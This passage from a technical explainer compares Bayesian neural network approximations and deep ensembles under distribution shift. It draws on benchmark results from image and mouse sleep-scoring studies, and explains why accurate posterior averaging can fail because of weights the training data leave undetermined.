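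where $q$ is the product of the Gaussians and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ is from the prior. Minimising this sum also brings $q$ as close as possible to the posterior in the same sense. The method stores two numbers per weight instead of one.

Assuming that the weights are independent can badly distort the uncertainty. Suppose the true posterior over two weights is Gaussian, with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.95. The best mean-field approximation gives each weight a variance of $1-0.95^2$, or about 0.10. If a prediction depends on the sum of the two weights, its true variance is 3.9, but its variance under the approximation is 0.195, which is 20 times smaller. If the prediction depends on their difference, the approximate variance is about twice the true one.

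Monte Carlo dropout averages the predictions from many runs of a single trained network, each with a random part switched off. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) used 128 runs per image. The computation per prediction grows in proportion to the number of runs, but the storage doesn't increase. The designer chooses what share of the network to switch off, so the data determine only part of the spread in predictions across runs.

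The Laplace approximation starts from the MAP weights $w^*$ and measures how sharply $U$ rises around them:

$$U(w) \approx U(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-w^*)^\top H\,(w-w^*).$$

This is the shape of a Gaussian centred on $w^*$ with covariance $H^{-1}$. If the curvature in some direction is 4, the variance in that direction is 1/4. The matrix $H$ has as many rows and columns as there are weights, which makes it far too large for a whole network. The last-layer version therefore treats only the final layer's weights as uncertain. This takes very little compute because the earlier layers run once per input and only the last step is repeated.

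SWAG, short for stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian, continues to train a finished network at a constant learning rate. The weights keep moving because each step uses a different random batch of data. SWAG stores them at regular intervals, calculates their mean and covariance, and draws new networks from a Gaussian with that mean and covariance. Its Bayesian interpretation depends on this movement roughly tracing the posterior around a good solution. A simpler method, SWA, uses only the mean, so it produces a single network and does not average predictions.

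### Methods that average over several regions

Networks trained from different random starts usually end up in different regions of good weights. Some of these regions are copies of each other, because swapping two units within a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights without changing any prediction. Averaging over such copies doesn't help. Averaging is useful if the networks agree on the training data but disagree elsewhere. In the cow and camel example, small changes to the weights of a network that uses shape would probably not turn it into one that uses the background, so a method that explores only nearby weights might miss the uncertainty about a cow on sand.

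A deep ensemble takes one point from each region. MultiSWAG runs SWAG from each member of an ensemble and samples around each solution. MultiSWA averages the predictions of several SWA networks.

Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, compared most of these methods on the same task. Their settings imply the following costs, relative to one ordinary network:

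| Method | Training | Network runs per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| MAP model | 1 | 1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1, plus the curvature | 1, plus 30 cheap draws |
| SWAG | 1.1 | 30 |
| Mean-field variational inference, starting from the MAP model | 2.5 | 30 |
| Langevin dynamics, starting from the MAP model | 2.5 | 30 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 10 | 10 |
| MultiSWAG with ten regions | 11 | 300 |

SWAG adds little training but needs three times as many runs per prediction as a deep ensemble. It also needs memory to store past settings of the weights. Sørensen and colleagues kept the last 100 to describe how the weights vary together.

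### Do ensembles count as Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced deep ensembles in 2017 as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks, and Ovadia and colleagues still list them as non-Bayesian. Seligmann and colleagues follow Wilson and Izmailov's later interpretation, in which an ensemble crudely approximates the posterior by putting all the probability on a few points.

One objection is that an ensemble gives every member the same weight. In the toy case from the first section, settings A and B had posterior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which gave "cat" a probability of 0.58. An ensemble of A and B would give 0.50. How often training ends in a region depends on the training procedure and need not match that region's posterior probability. With more members, the ensemble approaches the average over training outcomes, which may differ from the Bayesian average.

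The argument for counting deep ensembles as Bayesian is that no practical method computes the Bayesian average exactly, and ten points from different regions of weight space may estimate it better than thousands from one region. Seligmann and colleagues tested this by comparing each method's predictions on CIFAR-10 with those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Modern single-region methods came closer to the Monte Carlo predictions than deep ensembles did, and ensembles of those methods came closer still. Deep ensembles may therefore work well for some reason other than closely matching the posterior.

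Averaging also has an advantage that does not depend on Bayes' rule. An ensemble's log score is never worse than the average log score of its members, whatever the distribution of inputs, because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. For example, if two networks give the true label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their average log-probability is −1.20, while the log of their average probability, 0.5, is −0.69. The same holds for squared error. Averaging does not guarantee that the ensemble gets more labels right or ranks its answers better.

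### Tests from 2019 and 2023

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison under shift. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on 80 corrupted versions of the test images, made with 16 kinds of damage, such as blur, at five intensities. The labels stayed the same, so this was covariate shift. They used two measures of the probabilities, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth, summed over the labels. Expected calibration error groups the answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The table gives the median over the corrupted versions:

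| Method | CIFAR-10, Brier | CIFAR-10, calibration error | ImageNet, Brier | ImageNet, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.425 | 0.127 | 0.733 | 0.102 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.049 | 0.726 | 0.072 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.349 | 0.034 | 0.754 | 0.043 |
| Dropout in the last layer | 0.416 | 0.136 | 0.723 | 0.071 |
| Variational inference, last layer | 0.431 | 0.135 | 0.766 | 0.106 |
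| Variational inference | 0.363 | 0.064 | – | – |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.299 | 0.037 | 0.667 | 0.032 |

Deep ensembles had the best Brier scores on both datasets. Their calibration advantage on CIFAR-10 appeared mainly under heavy corruption. The upper quartile of calibration error was 0.110 for the ensemble, compared with 0.174 for dropout, 0.180 for temperature scaling and 0.288 for the single network. The ensemble also became less reliable as the shift grew.

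Ovadia and colleagues found that doubling the number of filters in the single network and in the dropout network did not improve either one under medium or heavy shift. Ensembles did help, and most of the gain came with the first five members.

Temperature scaling worked well on familiar images because its one constant was fitted to similar validation images, but that constant did not suit badly damaged images. Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift in a dataset of 37 million online advertisements by replacing some of the categories with random ones. On this shifted data, temperature scaling gave worse Brier scores than using the network without it.

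They also conclude that last-layer methods did worse than a single network on shifted images. Their results are more mixed, because last-layer dropout had a slightly better median Brier score than the single network on both datasets. This gain was only a small fraction of the ensemble's.

Mean-field variational inference was the most robust method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, although it had the lowest accuracy on undamaged digits. It did well on CIFAR-10, but Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to get working on ImageNet, and it failed on the advertising data. They warn that a method's rank on MNIST is a poor guide to its rank on other datasets.

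Artificial corruptions may not resemble the shifts that occur in real use. Seligmann and colleagues therefore used six datasets with natural shifts from the WILDS collection, including wildlife photographs, satellite images, pictures of cells, product reviews and online comments. For five of the six datasets, training started from a network already trained on a similar task.

Averaging several single-region approximations generally improved accuracy and calibration by a significant margin. In experiments adapting large language models, however, ensembles failed and a variational method for the last layer was much more accurate.

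Seligmann and colleagues also introduced a signed calibration error, which is negative when a model is mostly overconfident and positive when it is mostly underconfident. Ordinary calibration error does not distinguish the two cases. The difference matters for abstention because, under Chow's rule, an overconfident classifier answers too often and an underconfident one abstains too often.

Seligmann and colleagues left a seventh WILDS dataset, Camelyon17, out of their main comparison because they found that most of the loss in performance came from batch normalisation rather than from the unfamiliar images. Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal features using averages from the training data.

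### Sleep scoring in mice and rats

Sørensen and colleagues tested nine methods on a task where the shifts came from real changes of laboratory, genotype and species. Researchers who study sleep record electrical signals from an animal's brain and muscles, then label every four seconds as wakefulness, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. The models learned from 169 day-long recordings of ordinary mice, with about 3.5 million labels. The shifted test data came from five groups of animals:

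| Group | Recordings | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Mice with a form of narcolepsy | 28 | Genotype |
| Two groups of ordinary mice | 4 and 6 | Laboratory |
| Mutant mice | 4 | Laboratory and genotype |
| Rats | 8 | Laboratory and species |

The study used U-Sleep, a convolutional network adapted from human sleep scoring, and CNN-GRU, which combines a convolutional network with a recurrent one that follows the signal over time. All settings were chosen on ordinary mice from the training source, without using the shifted groups.

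The table gives averages over the five groups. Macro F1 measures how well a model finds each sleep stage without false alarms, averaged over the three stages with equal weight. Log predictive density is the average log-probability of the correct label. Higher is better for both, and lower is better for the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC).

| Method | U-Sleep: F1 | Log density | AURC | CNN-GRU: F1 | Log density | AURC |
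|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP model | 76.0 | −0.481 | 0.054 | 77.1 | −0.423 | 0.055 |
| Temperature scaling | 76.0 | −0.460 | 0.054 | 77.1 | −0.396 | 0.055 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 76.0 | −0.481 | 0.054 | 77.1 | −0.423 | 0.055 |
| Variational gradient descent | 75.2 | −0.473 | 0.076 | 79.2 | −0.356 | 0.049 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 79.6 | −0.415 | 0.052 | 77.4 | −0.390 | 0.050 |
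| Langevin dynamics | 80.6 | −0.362 | 0.041 | 78.7 | −0.375 | 0.042 |
| SWA | 78.0 | −0.435 | 0.049 | 77.2 | −0.396 | 0.064 |
| SWAG | 79.2 | −0.376 | 0.041 | 78.8 | −0.361 | 0.052 |
| Deep ensemble | 82.1 | −0.299 | 0.027 | 79.7 | −0.347 | 0.036 |
| MultiSWA | 82.2 | −0.315 | 0.028 | 77.7 | −0.382 | 0.055 |
| MultiSWAG | 82.5 | −0.311 | 0.026 | 78.9 | −0.352 | 0.048 |

The MAP models scored 89.7 and 90.5 on macro F1 for familiar mice, and the best alternatives reached only 91.9. The gains were larger under shift, especially for U-Sleep. The deep ensemble's log density of −0.299 means that it typically assigned the correct label a probability of 0.74, compared with 0.62 for the MAP model.

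The inequality above partly explains the ensemble's better log density, but not its better AURC. AURC depends on both accuracy and how well the model ranks its answers by confidence, and accuracy rose from 84.6% for the U-Sleep MAP model to 88.9% for MultiSWAG. To separate ranking from accuracy, we can rescale each AURC so that 0 is perfect ordering at that model's accuracy and 1 is random ordering. The MAP model then scores about 0.29 and MultiSWAG about 0.19, which suggests that MultiSWAG also ranked its answers better. These figures are rough because they use averages over the five groups.

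SWA and SWAG use the same stored weights, but only SWAG averages predictions, so comparing them isolates the effect of averaging within one region. Under shift, SWAG had better log density and AURC than SWA with both networks. On familiar mice, SWA achieved most of SWAG's gain in macro F1. Averaging over regions mattered most for U-Sleep, where the deep ensemble had half the AURC of its individual networks.

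Last-layer Laplace gave the same results as MAP to the reported precision, probably because of the prior. Sørensen and colleagues chose the prior that gave the MAP model the best F1, which for U-Sleep had a variance of about 0.00009 per weight. Labels can only reduce the variance in this approximation, so the standard deviation of each last-layer weight was below 0.01. Kristiadi and colleagues showed that a very narrow prior returns the averaged confidence to the MAP level. Last-layer Laplace might therefore still help with a broader prior.

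Variational gradient descent also did not help U-Sleep. It uses a Gaussian with the same fixed variance for every weight and learns only the means. Its AURC was worse than the MAP model's on average but varied widely between training runs. The same method improved all three measures for CNN-GRU. MultiSWA did not improve the AURC of CNN-GRU, although it had one of the best results on familiar mice. Mean-field inference improved the F1 of U-Sleep under shift but raised its calibration error from 7.7% to 10.0%.

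Without model averaging, an older sleep-scoring model called Spindle had an accuracy of 88.6% on the shifted groups, nearly the same as MultiSWAG with U-Sleep. Spindle combines a convolutional network with a model of how sleep stages follow one another, and it standardises the signals within each recording. But its probabilities were much too confident, and its log density was −0.676. Its AURC of 0.043 was better than the MAP models' but worse than the deep ensembles'.

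### Which kinds of doubt improved

Two people independently scored four of the five shifted groups, so Sørensen and colleagues could check whether the models' predictions were more uncertain where the scorers disagreed. A disputed window had higher predictive entropy than an undisputed one 76% of the time for the U-Sleep MAP model, and between 71% and 77% of the time for every method with either network. Averaging therefore did not make human disagreement easier to detect.

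This is plausible if the scorers disagreed because the signal was ambiguous. Averaging over networks helps reveal missing knowledge, but a single network can learn that some signals have uncertain labels. Splitting the entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts did not consistently improve results either. In the U-Sleep ensemble, the aleatoric part detected disagreement slightly better than the total entropy (80% against 77%), and the epistemic part did worse (69%).

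Total uncertainty was the best abstention score for that ensemble, with an AURC of 0.027, compared with 0.031 for the epistemic part and 0.033 for the aleatoric part. This agrees with the theory in the previous section, because AURC counts every error, whether it comes from ambiguity or from missing knowledge.

Averaging often helped detect damaged signals. The U-Sleep MAP model was slightly more confident about windows with artefacts, such as electrical interference, than about clean ones. A damaged window had higher entropy than a clean one only 44% of the time. Langevin dynamics raised this to 66%.

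Averaging predictions can work well with one uncertainty score and poorly with another. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained networks on only 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and tried to separate other CIFAR-10 images from pictures of textures. The entropy of the averaged prediction was higher for a texture than for a CIFAR-10 image 97% of the time, compared with 96% for the entropy of an ordinary network's prediction. Mutual information was higher for the texture only 56% of the time, barely better than chance.

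### More than the inputs changed

The sleep data do not isolate covariate shift. A single person scored the training recordings and those of the mice with narcolepsy, which came from the drug company Lundbeck. The other groups came from three outside laboratories with their own scorers. Rodent sleep has no universally accepted scoring rules, so another laboratory could label the same signal differently, which would change $p(y|x)$. Sørensen and colleagues compared the predictions with both scorers' labels and averaged the results, but this cannot remove a difference between laboratories.

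Model averaging cannot account for such a difference. If every network learned one scorer's conventions, the networks' predictions will agree even where another laboratory would label the signal differently. Some of the remaining errors may therefore come from differences in labeling rather than differences between the animals.

The electrodes for the second input channel also differed, recording from deep in the brain in the training mice but from the surface in the outside laboratories. Because laboratory, equipment, scoring and species changed together, we cannot tell from the results how much each contributed.

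### How far to trust the rankings

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, examined how much such comparisons depend on the training data that happen to be available. They took one artificial and four real regression datasets and drew 50 random training sets of each size. They then trained six methods on every set and used a statistical model to estimate which one was better on average. The table shows the probability that Monte Carlo dropout beats a deep ensemble, judged by a score that compares the whole predicted distribution with the observed number:

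| Dataset | 30 examples | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Energy use of buildings | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 | – |
| Strength of concrete | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Movement of a robot arm | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Resistance of yachts | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | – | – |

On the energy data, dropout was almost certainly better than the ensemble with 50 examples and almost certainly worse with 200. On the yacht data, the ensemble was better at every size. A researcher who tested only one dataset at one size could have confidently favored either method, depending on which dataset and size they chose.

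A method that is almost certainly better on average may still do worse in the next experiment. On the artificial data with 50 examples, dropout was better by 0.015, and the probability that it was truly better on average was practically 1. But results varied so much between training sets that dropout would have come out ahead in only 72% of new experiments. The difference would have to be at least 0.021 for that chance to reach 80%.

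Zhan and colleagues trained small networks on at most 500 examples and tested them without distribution shift. The reversals they found therefore do not show that the rankings of Ovadia and colleagues or Sørensen and colleagues are wrong. Sørensen and colleagues had millions of labels, but these came from only 169 recordings, and neighbouring four-second windows are far from independent.

The sleep results are similarly limited by the small number of groups. Their error bars show variation from the random start of training, not variation across animals or laboratories. For the ensembles, the bars are probably also too narrow, because Sørensen and colleagues drew every ensemble from the same pool of 20 networks. Deep ensembles beat the average MAP model on every measure in the table with both networks, which fits the earlier results on images. The order among deep ensembles, MultiSWA and MultiSWAG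 is much less certain. MultiSWAG had the best average rank for log density, but the deep ensemble had the best log density with each network.

Results on familiar data are also an unreliable guide to this choice. Jordahn and colleagues (2025), whom Sørensen and colleagues cite, found that adding a spread around each member of an ensemble can improve predictions under shift while making them worse on familiar inputs. The CNN-GRU results show the opposite pattern. On familiar mice, MultiSWAG had a macro F1 of 91.9 and the deep ensemble 91.3, so choosing by that score would have favored MultiSWAG. Under shift, the deep ensemble did better, with an AURC of 0.036 compared with 0.048 for MultiSWAG.

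## Why can accurate Bayesian averaging do worse than a single network?

The methods compared so far only approximate the posterior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, found that a more accurate approximation can do worse under shift. They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a 20-layer image classifier (ResNet-20), using 512 of Google's TPU chips. Sampling 720 networks took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs and on damaged copies, averaged over all kinds and intensities of damage. The last column shows how often each method chose the same label as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the damaged copies.

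| Method | Ordinary images | Damaged images | Same label as Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% | – |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| Langevin dynamics, momentum and cyclical steps | 89.6% | 76.4% | 80.9% |

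Monte Carlo averaging beat the single network (the MAP model) by six points on ordinary images but lost this advantage on damaged ones. The worst case was the strongest pixelation, which leaves the pictures recognisable. Izmailov and colleagues report that the average was 44% accurate on these images, while the MAP model was 69% accurate.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues suggest that closer approximations to the posterior may be less robust. The two Langevin methods fit this pattern. But the single network and mean-field inference, which agreed least with Monte Carlo, were less accurate on damaged images than plain Langevin dynamics. So closeness to the posterior doesn't predict robustness by itself.

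### Digits, noise and house numbers

Izmailov and colleagues repeated the comparison on smaller networks. The following accuracies are for a fully connected network trained on MNIST digits:

| Test images | MAP model | Mean-field inference | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
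| Changed scale | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

More samples would not have helped much. On the brightened digits, accuracy was 23.7% with 10 sampled networks and 23.4% with 1,200.

A convolutional network gave similar results. With one common prior, its accuracy on brightened or foggy digits was no better than guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90%. When networks trained on handwritten digits were tested on house numbers (SVHN), the convolutional Bayesian average was nearly 20 points less accurate than the MAP model, but fully connected networks showed no such gap. Accurate averaging does not always do worse than a single network under shift. When a network trained on CIFAR-10 was tested on photographs from another collection, STL-10, averaging beat the MAP model, though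 not the ensemble.

### The pixel that is always black

Izmailov and colleagues trace much of the problem to weights that the training data leave undetermined. In MNIST, for example, the corner pixels are zero in every image, so the weights that multiply them never affect a training prediction.

Take a classifier that separates eights from zeros using two pixels. The centre pixel $x_1$ is 1 (white) in an eight and 0 in a zero, and the corner pixel $x_2$ is always 0 in training. A single ReLU unit computes

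$$h = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2),$$

and the score for "eight" is $20h-4$. The training labels depend on $w_1$ but not on $w_2$. If the prior treats the two weights as independent, the posterior is

$$p(w_1,w_2|\mathcal{D}) \propto \big[p(\mathcal{D}|w_1)\,p(w_1)\big]\;p(w_2).$$

The posterior of $w_2$ is therefore the same as its prior, however many images there are. Suppose this prior is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the labels fix $w_1$ at 0.4. With a black corner, an eight scores 4 and a zero scores −4, so the probability of "eight" is 0.98 for the eight and 0.02 for the zero.

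Now noise turns the corner white in a picture of a zero. The MAP model has $w_2 = 0$, where the prior density is highest, so it still gives "eight" a probability of 0.02. The Bayesian average uses random draws of $w_2$. In about 42% of them, $w_2$ exceeds 0.2 and the score becomes positive. The averaged probability of "eight" is 0.43, so "zero" is still more probable, but the classifier would abstain at any reasonable threshold.

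With more units, the same noise can cause a confident error. Suppose that the network has 100 such units, each with its own random corner weight, and computes the score from their average output. A negative corner weight leaves a unit at 0 while a positive one raises it, so the average output is about 0.40. This moves the score from −4 to about +4 in practically every sampled network, and the averaged probability of "eight" is 0.97. The networks agree on the wrong label, so a threshold of 0.90 does not prevent the error. (This example assumes that all 100 units count towards "eight". If the units pushed different sampled networks towards different labels, the errors would partly cancel and the average would be less confident.)

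Individual samples also did poorly in practice. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found that on digits with strong Gaussian noise, an ordinary trained network was right nearly 60% of the time and a single Monte Carlo sample only about 20%. Averaging many samples makes up for their weakness on clean digits, but on these noisy digits the average was still less accurate than the ordinary network.

### From one pixel to any linear dependence

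Pixels that vary can also cause this problem. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are equal in every training image. Then $w_1x_1+w_2x_2 = (w_1+w_2)x_1$, so the labels can determine the sum of the weights but not their difference. If noise in a test image makes the pixels unequal, the difference also affects the value of $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$.

Izmailov and colleagues prove this for any linear dependence. Suppose that every training input satisfies $\sum_j c_jx_j = c_0$ for some constants whose squares sum to one, and that the first-layer weights and biases have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance $\alpha^2$. For a unit with weights $w_j$ and bias $b$, the posterior then includes

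$$\sum_j c_jw_j - c_0b \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}(0,\alpha^2),$$

which is exactly the prior. MAP training sets this combination to zero. The proof rotates the coordinates so that the constant combination becomes a single input that is always zero. An independent Gaussian prior with equal variances looks the same after any rotation, so the argument for the black pixel applies again.

Real images also have combinations of pixels that hardly vary, and the sampled weights along those combinations followed the prior almost exactly. When Izmailov and colleagues added noise to MNIST along the 50 combinations that vary least in the training data, the Bayesian average lost accuracy, while the MAP model lost very little. The two were similarly robust to noise along the 50 combinations that vary most.

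A convolutional network slides a small filter across the image, so it applies the same weight to a black corner in one position and a pen stroke in another. For these networks, the linear dependence that matters is within the small patches the filter covers. Shifting the whole digit sideways barely changes the patches, whereas noise breaks the dependence between neighbouring pixels. This fits the results, in which averaging performed best under shifts, rotations and similar changes and was especially vulnerable to noise.

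Small training sets can cause the same problem without any shift, because some combinations of pixels will be constant by chance. With 50 training digits, the MAP model was 66.4% accurate and the Bayesian average 53.4%. With 1,000 digits, both were about 90% accurate.

Linear dependences matter because ordinary layers first compute a weighted sum of their inputs. Izmailov and colleagues also consider a network that multiplies powers of its inputs, $x^w$. If an input is always 1 in training, the training data don't determine its exponent, because $1^w = 1$ for every $w$. If $w$ has a standard normal prior and the input changes to 10, the factor $10^w$ averages about 14, whereas the MAP model, with $w=0$, keeps it at 1.

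### Why cheaper methods often escape

A deep ensemble averages MAP models whose undetermined weights are all near zero, so averaging doesn't bring the random weights back. Monte Carlo dropout switches off parts of one such model. SWAG builds its Gaussian from the late stages of training, when regularisation has already shrunk the undetermined weights, so their variance is small. Even without regularisation, ordinary training was fairly robust, because it usually starts from small weights and leaves the undetermined ones unchanged. Starting from larger weights made it less robust to most kinds of damage.

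Whether variational inference has this problem depends on the approximation it uses. A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix would have it, because it would reproduce the prior in every direction the data leave undetermined. The mean-field version treats weights as independent, so it generally cannot represent a wide spread in one combination of weights and a narrow spread in the others. It can still match the prior for the weights attached to a single black pixel. Izmailov and colleagues therefore say the problem can affect both variational inference and Langevin-type methods, but their explanation does not account for Langevin dynamics being the most accurate method on damaged CIFAR-10 images.

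Models that are linear in their parameters mostly avoid the loss of accuracy. In Bayesian linear regression, the posterior mean equals the MAP solution, so random weights with mean zero cancel in the averaged prediction. If an input moves a distance $d$ away from the subspace containing the training data, the prediction's variance grows by $\alpha^2d^2$ but its mean does not change. The ReLU in the digit example prevents the random weights from cancelling, because it turns symmetric weights into a positive average output.

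### A prior that follows the data

The remedy in Izmailov and colleagues is to give weights little freedom in directions where the inputs hardly vary. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, their prior for the first-layer weights is

$$p(w^{(1)}) = \mathcal{N}(0,\;\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I),$$

where $\alpha$ now sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance $\sigma_i^2$, the prior variance is $\alpha\sigma_i^2+\epsilon$. For the always-black corner, only $\epsilon$ remains. If that reduces the standard deviation of the corner weights in the 100-unit example from 1 to 0.01, the white corner moves the score from −4 only to about −3.92. For a convolutional layer, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the image patches. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

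This prior improved robustness for fully connected networks on MNIST and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, where it made the Bayesian average competitive with deep ensembles. For the convolutional network on MNIST, it raised accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise, which changes scattered pixels.

The covariance prior helped the same network little on brightened or foggy digits. Adding a constant to every pixel changes a filter's output by that constant times the sum of the filter's weights, and a large change can make a ReLU unit output zero across the whole image. A second prior, which keeps this sum small, greatly improved results on both kinds of digits but did not help with Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10 images with reduced contrast, the Bayesian average still did worse than the MAP model, even with the covariance prior.

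The covariance prior also assumes that directions with more variation should have larger weights. If digits are written on many kinds of wallpaper, the wallpaper may vary more than the digits, and the prior would then favour weights that respond to the wallpaper. The prior applies only to the first layer, but Izmailov and colleagues point out that a hidden unit that is inactive on all training images causes the same problem in later layers.

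### Cold posteriors

Another way to shrink random weights is to cool the posterior. A posterior at temperature $T$ is

$$p_T(w|\mathcal{D}) \propto \big[p(\mathcal{D}|w)\,p(w)\big]^{1/T}.$$

At $T=1$ this is the ordinary posterior, and as $T$ falls it concentrates around the settings with the highest density. In an undetermined direction with a Gaussian prior, the variance becomes $T\alpha^2$. With $T=0.01$, the corner weights in the 100-unit example have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, and the probability of "eight" for the noisy zero falls from 0.97 to 0.04.

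Wenzel and colleagues argued in 2020 that Bayesian neural networks need cooling to predict well even without a shift. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of cooling to data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image. Using Wenzel and colleagues' code, they found that cooling from $T=1$ to $T=0.1$ raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 87.5% to 91.1% with augmentation, but lowered it from 86.9% to 85.2% without augmentation. Augmentation doesn't fit easily into Bayes' rule, because the altered copies are not independent new examples.

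Under shift, cooling helped only with some kinds of damage. On noisy MNIST digits, a temperature of 0.001 brought the Monte Carlo average up to the level of ordinary training. When Izmailov and colleagues tried cooling on more kinds of damage, it helped with some types of noise, made performance worse on brightened or striped images, and gave no significant improvement on average. Something else probably contributes to the failure, because if random weights on black pixels were the only cause, cooling should also have helped with brightness, which lights those pixels.

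One possibility is that sampled networks are more sensitive to small changes of any kind. Izmailov and colleagues argue that settings sampled from low-density parts of the posterior lie in sharper regions, where the training loss rises quickly around them, and that a shift harms them more. Consistent with this, *Flat Posterior Does Matter For Bayesian Model Averaging* (2024) reports that averaging designed for flatter regions kept its log-likelihood relatively stable as image damage increased.

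### Does confidence fall along with accuracy?

Low accuracy may be acceptable in a classifier that can abstain, if its confidence is low on the inputs it gets wrong. Neither of the two Monte Carlo studies reports selective risk or a risk-coverage curve, so they do not show directly whether abstention would make up for the Bayesian average's low accuracy. They do report calibration and log-likelihood, with mixed results.

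Izmailov and colleagues found that, for the small convolutional network on damaged CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian average had better log-likelihood and calibration error than the MAP model on average, but was much worse than a deep ensemble under heavy damage. On the strongest pixelation and impulse noise, the Bayesian average was worse than the MAP model on both measures. For ResNet-20 at the highest damage intensity, the Bayesian average had slightly worse log-likelihood than the MAP model, averaged over the kinds of damage. The covariance prior was the only Bayesian variant that consistently matched the ensemble on log-likelihood and calibration.

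These figures don't show whether the average was over- or underconfident on damaged images. On undamaged images, the average was underconfident and the single network was very overconfident. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues noticed that individual Monte Carlo samples were often overconfident, with the probability of the true label jumping between nearly 0 and nearly 1 from one sample to the next. The average was still well calibrated because the samples made different mistakes. Averaging protects against overconfidence in this way only while the samples disagree, which they don't in the 100-unit example.

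Even perfectly ordered confidence could not recover all of the lost accuracy. By the perfect-ordering bound, a classifier with 44% accuracy can answer at most 44% of inputs without error, and one with 69% accuracy can answer up to 69%. Averaging could therefore avoid errors on pixelated images by abstaining and still be a bad choice, because it would have to abstain on images that a single network labels correctly.

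Bayesian averaging did tend to be less confident about unfamiliar categories. When trained on CIFAR-10, it was more confident about a CIFAR-10 image than about a house number 88% of the time, compared with 85% for a deep ensemble. But this measures how well confidence detects out-of-distribution images, not how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

Bayesian averaging did better in a test with misleading cues. Izmailov and colleagues trained networks on MNIST images with ten added pixels that revealed the label, then tested them without those pixels. For the convolutional network, Bayesian averaging reached 64.3% accuracy, compared with 48.6% for the MAP model and 73.0% for an ensemble. Its log-likelihood was also better than the MAP model's, at −1.33 against −2.21. For the fully connected network, however, averaging improved accuracy from 88.7% to 90.8% but worsened the log-likelihood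 from −0.53 to −0.60. The covariance prior lowered that log-likelihood further, to −1.15, because the misleading pixels varied a lot in training and so received large weights.

### Is the prior at fault?

Wilson's workshop talk *When Bayesian Orthodoxy Can Go Wrong* describes the poor results as a surprise, since people expect Bayesian methods to give more reasonable predictions for inputs far from the training data. However, the calculation in the digit example is correct. If the labelling rule really had come from that prior, a white corner would be good evidence for an eight, and the MAP model would be wrong to disregard it. The conclusion is absurd because nobody who knows about digits believes what the prior expresses. In the shape-and-background example, by contrast, the same lack of learning gave useful doubt because both hypotheses were plausible.

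The experiments mostly support blaming the prior, since changing it in a single layer recovered much of the lost accuracy. Replacing the Gaussian with other standard distributions did not solve the problem, because those priors still allowed large random weights on pixels that never vary. It is also hard to choose a better prior by testing on ordinary images, because Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found that a wide range of prior variances gave good results on them.

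Another possible explanation is that the model class is wrong, but Izmailov and colleagues reject this because the class contains the MAP model, which performs much better under the shift. The usual danger with a wrong model class is that the posterior narrows around a bad rule, but here it fails to narrow. However, if the prior counts as part of the model, a prior that gives most of its probability to absurd rules makes the model wrong too.

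*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) criticizes the classical model because all the extra uncertainty has to come from the parameters. It proposes a Bayesian model that becomes less certain for inputs far from the training data, and reports better accuracy, calibration and robustness than existing methods on real and simulated data. But a classifier that is less certain about every unfamiliar input will also abstain on inputs that it could label easily.

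### Priors over functions

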